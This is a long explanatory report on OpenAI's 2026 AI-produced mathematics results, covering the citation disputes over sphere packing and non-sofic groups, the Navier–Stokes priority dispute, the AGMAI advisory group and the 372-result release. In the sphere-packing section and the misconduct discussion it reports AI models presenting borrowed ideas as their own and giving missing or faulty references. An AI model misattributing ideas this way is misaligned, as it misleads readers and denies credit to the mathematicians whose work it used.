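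Miller is right that OpenAI should have cited the paper. The original manuscript's reference list for this result includes two other papers he co-wrote, but not that one. It is less clear whether OpenAI claimed the idea as its own. The manuscript cites handbooks for the Mellin formulas and describes the main one as standard. But in the model-written account, the step comes right after a failed approach, so a reader would naturally take it for the model's own idea.

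Scientific American reports that the proof "hinges on" an argument that first appeared in the 2016 paper, which is a stronger claim than Miller makes. Miller writes of introducing a tool. He and Cohn used it to explore two particular dimensions, while the new theorem concerns what happens as the dimension grows without limit.

Miller thinks the 2016 paper was surely in the model's training data, and asks what else could explain the resemblance. The model may instead have got the idea from textbooks, since the Mellin transform is a natural choice for functions that depend only on distance. But a human author who rediscovered the idea would still have to look for earlier uses of it, and OpenAI had spent the previous autumn promoting its models' skill at literature search. This earlier use was easy to find. When Miller searched Google for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform", his paper was the first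 result, though OpenAI's own release had overtaken it an hour later.

### A group that is not sofic

Fournier-Facio's footnote is about a result in group theory. A group is a collection of moves that you can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. The whole numbers also form a group if you treat each one as an instruction such as "add 5".

A group is sofic if you can imitate any finite part of it, as accurately as you like, by rearranging a finite set of objects. For example, you can imitate the whole numbers up to 100 by seating 1,000 people at a round table and letting "add 5" mean that everyone moves five seats to the left. Moving five seats and then seven is the same as moving twelve, and different numbers always produce different moves. For other groups, the imitation may go wrong for a small fraction of the objects, as long as different members of the group send nearly all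 the objects to different places.

Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea of a sofic group in 1999, and Benjamin Weiss then asked whether every countable group is sofic. Mathematicians proved that several large classes of groups are sofic, and for more than 25 years nobody found an exception.

OpenAI's proof supposes that a certain group is sofic and derives a contradiction. It relies on two earlier theorems about the network you get by linking each object to the places where the group's basic moves send it:

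- In 2016 Gábor Kun proved that if the group has a kind of rigidity called property (T), then a negligible amount of editing splits the network into expanders. These are networks so well connected that you can't separate a large part without cutting many links.
- In 2019 Kun and Andreas Thom studied imitations that consist of a single expander. Suppose a second group J commutes with the first, meaning that it makes no difference which group's move you make first. They showed that J must then be "locally embeddable into finite groups": for every finite part of J's multiplication table, some finite group contains an exact copy.

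The two theorems can't be combined directly, because Kun's theorem gives many expanders and the 2019 Kun–Thom theorem requires one. If there are two identical expanders, for instance, J might swap them. The swap commutes with everything the first group does, but it doesn't act within either expander, so the Kun–Thom theorem can't be applied.

Astra got around this by using a group G made from a smaller group Γ, which has property (T), and a few extra moves, each of which maps Γ onto a copy of itself inside Γ. This self-similarity makes it possible to match the expanders with one another and extract one that meets the conditions of the 2019 theorem. So if G is sofic, a subgroup J in the right position must be locally embeddable into finite groups. Astra then chose Thompson's group V as J, because V is not locally embeddable into finite groups, and built a suitable G from matrices over the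 binary Leavitt algebra. In this algebra, a two-by-two matrix of elements behaves like a single element, which provides the self-similarity.

Thom, of the Dresden University of Technology, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". Fournier-Facio finds the statement linking G and J more novel than its proof. He writes that experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved the statement but might never have thought of it. There were countless possible ways to strengthen the 2019 theorem, many of them false or useless, and an AI model has the time to "throw things at the wall and see what sticks".

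His own work provided a good test of this view. He saw an early version of the proof on 31 July and posted a different non-sofic group on the evening of 1 August. He kept Astra's statement but replaced the Leavitt algebra with standard methods he already knew. This suggests that specialists had been missing the statement.

The claim that there had been no progress for a decade is open to question. Kun posted his paper in June 2016, just over ten years before the announcement, and Kun and Thom posted theirs in January 2019. OpenAI could reply that neither paper is progress "on the main result", since neither contains a non-sofic group. But the final proof depends on the 2019 theorem, and most readers would take "no progress" to mean that mathematicians had been stuck.

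OpenAI's manuscript contradicted that impression. The Rényi Institute (2026), where Kun works, wrote on 4 August that the manuscript "explicitly identifies" the two theorems as the principal inputs to this part of the proof. The institute would have had reason to complain if its own researcher had gone uncredited. Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best with attribution, and he blamed "the big PR machine" for the announcement. Scientific American's report that both results use earlier ideas "without properly citing them" is right about sphere packing but too harsh on the group theory.

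### Correctness, novelty and credit

| | Sphere packing | Non-sofic groups |
|---|---|---|
| Is the proof correct? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the theorem new? | Yes | Yes |
| Which parts are older? | The Cohn–Elkies method; using the Mellin transform on its functions | The theorems of 2016 and 2019 |
| Did the original manuscript credit them? | The method, but not Cohn and Miller | Yes |

Lean can help only with the first row, and even there people have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Lean would accept the sphere packing file whether or not OpenAI cited Cohn and Miller, and even if somebody had published the same theorem in 1990.

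The best evidence of novelty is how specialists have since treated the results. On 7 August Kun and Thom posted a paper that uses Astra's statement to construct further non-sofic groups. In October, Sandhu and Thom's *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group* (2026) credited OpenAI with the first proof that non-sofic groups exist. Thom had little reason to be generous, since he had co-written one of the papers that the announcement left out.

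A proof can also be correct, new and hard to learn from. Henry Yuen's 2016 theorem was the starting point for the result on quantum games. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he criticizes the new proof for spending pages on routine preparation and then introducing the crucial step "without any fuss or fanfare". He would normally suspect that whoever wrote such a paper was hiding something. The Lean proof didn't help him, because it doesn't explain why anyone would try this approach. Such writing also makes it harder to give credit, because readers can't easily tell which steps are new and which came from somebody else.

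### Was it misconduct?

Miller told Scientific American that OpenAI was "running roughshod over the work of others" and doing so "in a deliberate way". He called the problem "completely systematic" and thought it "points to research misconduct". The headline attributes this charge to "experts", but in the article only Miller makes it.

OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". It promised "small updates" to the paper that week, and Weisstein's *Soficity Conjecture* lists a revision dated 6 August. Ten days later, Miller added to his statement that he had still heard nothing from the company.

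The evidence that OpenAI acted deliberately is weak. Miller himself offers two possible explanations, neither of which involves intent. Either OpenAI was careless about citations or its model could not find them, and he says he would like to believe the second. He also stopped reading after the second page, so he did not show that the problem was systematic.

Others had found a pattern, however. In May, Scientific American reported Melanie Matchett Wood's warning that AI tends to present every idea as its own. In June, referees for First Proof found missing or faulty references in nine of ChatGPT's ten answers. By August, OpenAI therefore had good reason to check its model's citations with special care, and negligence seems a fair charge, at least for sphere packing.

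OpenAI had written in its announcement that attribution should "honestly reflect how a result was produced" and that it would be misleading to claim human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI. It also expressed respect for the signers of the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union had endorsed in June. According to SiliconANGLE, the declaration warns that AI companies are "threatening the integrity of proof and attribution". But OpenAI's statement covers only whether a person or a machine produced the argument. In it, OpenAI promises nothing to the earlier mathematicians whose ideas the machine used, and accepts responsibility only for correctness.

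Some of the criticism was about originality. Scientific American described the group theory proof as pasting together ideas from the literature, and denied that it showed a "profound intellectual leap". But mathematicians combine known ideas all the time. Kun and Thom built on Astra's statement within a week, just as Astra had built on their theorem, and Fournier-Facio describes his own construction as "a rather standard argument". This is a good answer to the charge that the result is unoriginal, but it doesn't address Miller's criticism, because mathematicians are supposed to name the people whose ideas they combine.

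Fournier-Facio's paper also shows how mathematicians usually repair such omissions. In the two weeks after he posted it, two colleagues pointed out missing citations, others corrected a mathematical slip, and another simplified the last step. He writes that these corrections are possible "only when the author is named" and an email address is given. He invites readers to compare OpenAI's manuscript, which lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Miller had looked for a contact address and found none.

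### Compared with October 2025

The day after the release, SiliconANGLE reminded its readers of Weil's deleted post about ten Erdős problems. Both times OpenAI announced ten results and understated what people had done before, but the October 2025 error was more serious. GPT-5 had not solved those problems, as OpenAI claimed, but had done a useful literature search that found existing solutions. The August 2026 theorems were new. OpenAI's sentence about the missing decade of progress misstated the history of the problems, but that mistake doesn't affect any of the ten results.

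The two mistakes have a common cause. Weil claimed that no earlier solutions existed, and in its August announcement OpenAI claimed in a single sentence that there had been no recent progress on any of ten problems. Nobody can responsibly make either claim without searching the literature and asking specialists. A search like GPT-5's in October could have found the papers by Kun and Thom and by Cohn and Miller before the announcement.

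OpenAI was less open about correcting its August announcement than Weil had been about his earlier mistake. Weil had posted under his own name and publicly admitted the mistake the same day. The August announcement was unsigned, and OpenAI took two days to remove the sentence, apparently without telling readers it had been wrong.

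## The Navier–Stokes dispute and the release of 372 results

On 8 September 2026, just over five weeks after the ten August results, OpenAI announced that a newer model had settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The night before, a mathematician had publicly criticized how the company went about it. The mathematician had spent most of a year on closely related questions, partly with OpenAI's tools.

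### What the model proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them for aircraft design, weather forecasts and the study of blood flow. They apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, at every point of the fluid. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure divided by its density, ν measures its viscosity, or internal friction, and f is an outside force such as gravity or a propeller. The left-hand side is the acceleration. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, means that the fluid can't be compressed.

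Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so a singularity would show that the equations had stopped describing real fluids. Viscosity tends to smooth out motion, and Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, recalls in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that ten years ago "nobody believed" these equations had singularities.

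The official problem offers four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles it. Under A and B, a fluid with no outside force always keeps moving smoothly, in infinite space or in a space that repeats periodically. Under C and D, a smooth outside force can make the flow break down in the same two settings. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the model proved both C and D. In its example, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force sets it moving, and the speed grows without limit while the total energy stays finite.

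If you choose how a fluid moves, you can use the Navier–Stokes equation to calculate the force that would produce that motion. This makes it easy to construct a flow that breaks down, provided the force may become infinite too. The difficulty is keeping the force smooth, which requires the other terms in the equation to become enormous and still cancel almost exactly.

The model achieved this with a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti. The energy stays finite because the fast region keeps shrinking. For example, if the speed doubles while the region's volume falls to an eighth, the energy in it halves.

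This settles the prize problem as its official text defines it, but not whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. Without that force, the fluid in OpenAI's example would stay at rest. Scientific American reports that most experts leave the force out when they write the problem down because they assumed it made no difference.

### Ten thousand agents

OpenAI had begun training the model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and they set the half-trained model to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. They ran it as groups of agents, copies of the model that could run code, read a stored version of the internet and send messages within their group. Some groups received statements A and B, and others received C and D.

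The first success was on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that such a fluid can develop a singularity without any outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium Prize Problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

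The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours formalizing the proof and checking it in Lean.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents generated on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The 130 billion generated on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million. In August, OpenAI had put the cost of a solution at about $200.

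OpenAI doesn't report that people gave the agents any mathematical ideas of their own, so the proof probably counts as autonomous. But people decided which problem looked promising and which ideas to pass between groups, much as OpenAI's staff had done during First Proof.

### Two accounts of the same week

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University was the mathematician who objected. He had been working privately with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

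Buckmaster and Alpöge were building on a method Córdoba developed with his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The method layers infinitely many well-behaved flows into what Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade" that ends in a singularity. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the forces can add up to a rough one. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had produced a singularity in a version of the Euler equations, but the force was rough. Buckmaster and Alpöge set out to make it smooth.

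| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Find a proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force | |
| 22 August | Verify it in Lean | |
| 28 August | | Starts training the new model |
| 1 September | | Hears the rumour and launches its agents |
| 5 September | | Obtains the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | Learn of OpenAI's proof | Finishes the Lean check and contacts them |
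| 7 September | Publish just before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Announces its result |

Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend longer making their proofs readable, but they published early after word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologized that one of their three papers "can only be described as AI slop".

In the passages Willison quotes, Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI when it had first prompted the model and got no direct answer for some time. By his account, it was eventually agreed that work had started only in the previous few days, after information about his own work had reached the company.

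OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster publish first, or to have him write the paper about its result, but it did not want Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge works for a competitor. Buckmaster turned both offers down.

OpenAI confirms that a rumour prompted its work and that it later realized the rumour was about these two men. It says it contacted them only after completing its own proof, believing they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and offered a joint announcement that would recognize their priority. They had instead solved the Euler problem with a smooth force, and OpenAI credits them as the first to do so. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of their work before publication. Scientific American reports that the company denied all the allegations.

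Both sides agree that news of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work set off OpenAI's effort, but they disagree about what else may have reached the company. Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI had solved the version with a smooth force, which very few people were working on. OpenAI says it gave all four versions to its agents, in which case it would have tried that one without a tip. It also says it offered to show the two mathematicians all its prompts, which would be a good way to check.

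Willison thinks OpenAI saw an opportunity to show off its latest model and didn't think hard enough about how it would look to scoop people who had been using its products. He compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for AI agents to find it. If rumours work this way in mathematics, researchers have a reason to keep quiet about promising work or to rush it out, as Buckmaster and Alpöge did. This would be a loss for mathematics even if OpenAI never touched their data.

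### What OpenAI could not rule out

OpenAI wrote that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". It added that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

Both statements can be true, because the first is about whether anyone looked up the two men's files during the project and the second is about what the model learned in training. A draft proof still contains the mathematics after the names are removed. The dates don't rule out training on their drafts either, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had their Euler proof almost two weeks before OpenAI began training the model, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex.

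There is no public evidence that the model learned from those drafts, and Buckmaster does not claim to know that it did. OpenAI points out that the proofs differ significantly and that its own Euler result needs no outside force. This makes it unlikely that the model copied their Euler proof, but is weaker evidence about Navier–Stokes, where the model also used a smooth force. OpenAI could help settle the question by searching the training data for the drafts and publishing what it finds. Willison complains more generally that he has never learned what AI companies mean when they say that customers' data is "used to improve model performance".

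The debt to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa is much clearer. Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on their work. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, considers the pair the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. The main text of OpenAI's announcement mentions Jean Leray's work of 1934 but not Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. The omission was careless, coming a month after the dispute over credit for the August results.

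### An advisory group of mathematicians

On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model had now resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It gave no details of the solutions, so outsiders had nothing to check for the next 15 days. Even Weil's deleted post had listed ten problem numbers that anyone could look up.

The group named in that title, AGMAI for short, is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had approached some of its members about an external advisory board. They set up an independent group instead, with OpenAI's agreement, and invited others to join. AGMAI advises any AI company whose models may affect mathematics, but has no power over what the companies do.

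AGMAI's nine members include the physicist Edward Witten and several mathematicians who had already examined OpenAI's claims. Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood contributed to the companion paper on the unit distance proof, and Martin Hairer and Nikhil Srivastava helped to organise First Proof. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that the members are unpaid and have signed nothing limiting what they may say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. He says the group grew out of OpenAI's response to the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. He admits the group may do "a terrible job" of representing mathematicians, though he hopes not.

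The group asked mathematicians how AI companies should release their results, and more than 600 replied. It published its advice on 29 September in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026). The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use, and the rest of its advice is for companies that do so anyway.

If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, the group recommends the traditional route of a preprint, a journal submission and talks. It wrote longer recommendations for proofs that nobody yet understands.

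OpenAI released its results a week later, on 6 October. In OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company wrote that it had drawn on the group's advice. It followed some of the recommendations, partly followed others and ignored the first:

| The group's recommendation | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Called it "important to continue" |
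| Search for related work, cite it and write readable papers | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository while exploring community-hosted ones |
| Publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Summarized the reasoning for ten results and gave an average for computing |
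| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Released many Lean proofs and promised more |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the problems attempted |
| Pay for work on understanding the results, and let independent bodies allocate the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to follow |

The weakest part is the treatment of earlier work. The group wanted companies to search the literature for related ideas before a release, even if the model had found those ideas independently. But citing earlier work properly in hundreds of papers would have taken time, and the group had also asked companies to release results as soon as possible.

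### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. On average, a result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the repository's figures four days after the release:

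- OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so it reported results on about 9% of them.
- It counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, or about 234. That is about 6% of the problems it had tried.
- For another 27%, it had solved special cases.
- A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the results.
- Ten results came with the prompts, and the same ten with a summary of the model's attempts.

Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

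They also point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. The two figures may well describe different sets of problems, and a model can look nearly five times as successful on one set as on another. AGMAI therefore asked companies to explain how they choose problems as well as how many they try.

The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1. According to the Riemann hypothesis, that real part is always 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region at each edge of this range, and the region narrowed towards nothing as the imaginary part grew. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8.

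The proof therefore puts a much tighter limit on the error in the standard estimate of how many primes there are below a number x. The error is at most roughly x^(7/8), or about 10¹⁴ when x = 10¹⁶. The full Riemann hypothesis would give a limit of roughly x^(1/2), or about 10⁸.

This proof has a Lean version, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for mistranslation. According to the paper, its contribution is making two existing methods work together. This is the same kind of achievement as the unit distance proof, on a larger scale. The proof did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so the three-hour average is probably a poor guide to the resources it took.

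*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the results in computer science and combinatorics. One concerns a close relative of the unit distance problem, which asks how many colours are needed to colour every point of a flat surface so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Seven are enough, and mathematicians had known since 2018 that four are not. The new result shows that five are not enough either. Another paper gives a faster way to multiply large matrices. Doubling the size of the matrices takes eight times as much work with the method taught in school, and just under five times as much with the new one.

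### Withdrawn and repaired papers

On 7 October, less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on it. By 10 October, the repository's public history showed three withdrawals, and Leech and colleagues counted 14 other proofs that needed repairs. They consider this normal for research mathematics.

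Seventeen problems among 722 manuscripts is a little over 2%, but the true error rate could be higher. Four days is little time to find mistakes, and most of the results had no complete Lean proof. OpenAI warned in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Leech and colleagues write that, even for the formalized results, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

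The three withdrawals also show how errors can spread when papers build on one another. One of the most important papers in the release contains the model's proposed proof that no computer program can decide, for every equation of the same kind as y² = x³ − 2, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new papers from the release, and no one had confirmed either by 10 October. If each of the three papers had an independent 95% chance of being right, there would be only an 86% chance that the whole proof was sound.

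OpenAI's public history of corrections is an improvement on deleting a post. Deletion also removes the record of the false claim. People who believed it may never find out that it was wrong, and anyone who wants to know what happened has to rely on copies and quotations. OpenAI's repository shows which paper failed, when and why, and which others failed with it. A mathematician who has already used one of those papers can find out that the result no longer stands.

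Readers can also work out from the number of attempts that the model produced nothing OpenAI thought worth releasing for roughly nine problems in ten. Weil's post and the ten August results had shown them only the successes. Readers still can't tell how often the model produced a convincing but false proof that OpenAI caught before publication. A mathematician using such a model would need that number most, because someone has to find those errors. OpenAI also controls the repository, so it still decides what to disclose.

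### Excitement, alarm and the question of access

The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) describes a profession split between excitement and alarm. It quotes Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, as saying that if a human had produced one of the new proofs, it would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". The number theorist Frank Calegari called the zeta function theorem "a very strong intermediate result" and said nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues called the overall success rate "insanely impressive" but criticized OpenAI for describing its summaries as "reasoning traces".

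Siobhan Roberts, who wrote the Straits Times article for The New York Times, reports that experts expect graduate students to feel the upheaval most. A thesis problem that takes a student three years may now take a private model three hours, and the student can't know in advance which problems are safe. Peer review is another worry, because a mathematician who read one of the 722 manuscripts every working day would need almost three years to finish.

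Some mathematicians object less to the results than to OpenAI's exclusive use of the model. Capucci (2026) welcomed AGMAI's recommendations, including its request that companies not do this at all, and liked its remark that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access to their best models. Access would let outsiders measure failure rates and choose their own problems. Publishing all the prompts would be an easier first step. It would show how much guidance the model had received, though outsiders could not repeat the experiment without the model.

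OpenAI says it is waiting because new mathematics may have a wide range of applications, and it has to think carefully about how to make these abilities widely available. In October, it wrote that it was working to release the model responsibly. The argument for caution is reasonable, but it also applies to publishing powerful results, and OpenAI had just published hundreds of them.

Later that month, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how the profession should adapt. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they recommended lasting partnerships with the companies, as long as the mathematical community guides those partnerships. This was a friendlier position than AGMAI's. They want departments to change how they hire and judge people, because the relative value of different kinds of mathematical work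 is changing quickly. They also want more training and money for students and young researchers, and shared libraries of formal proofs that subject experts help build and maintain.
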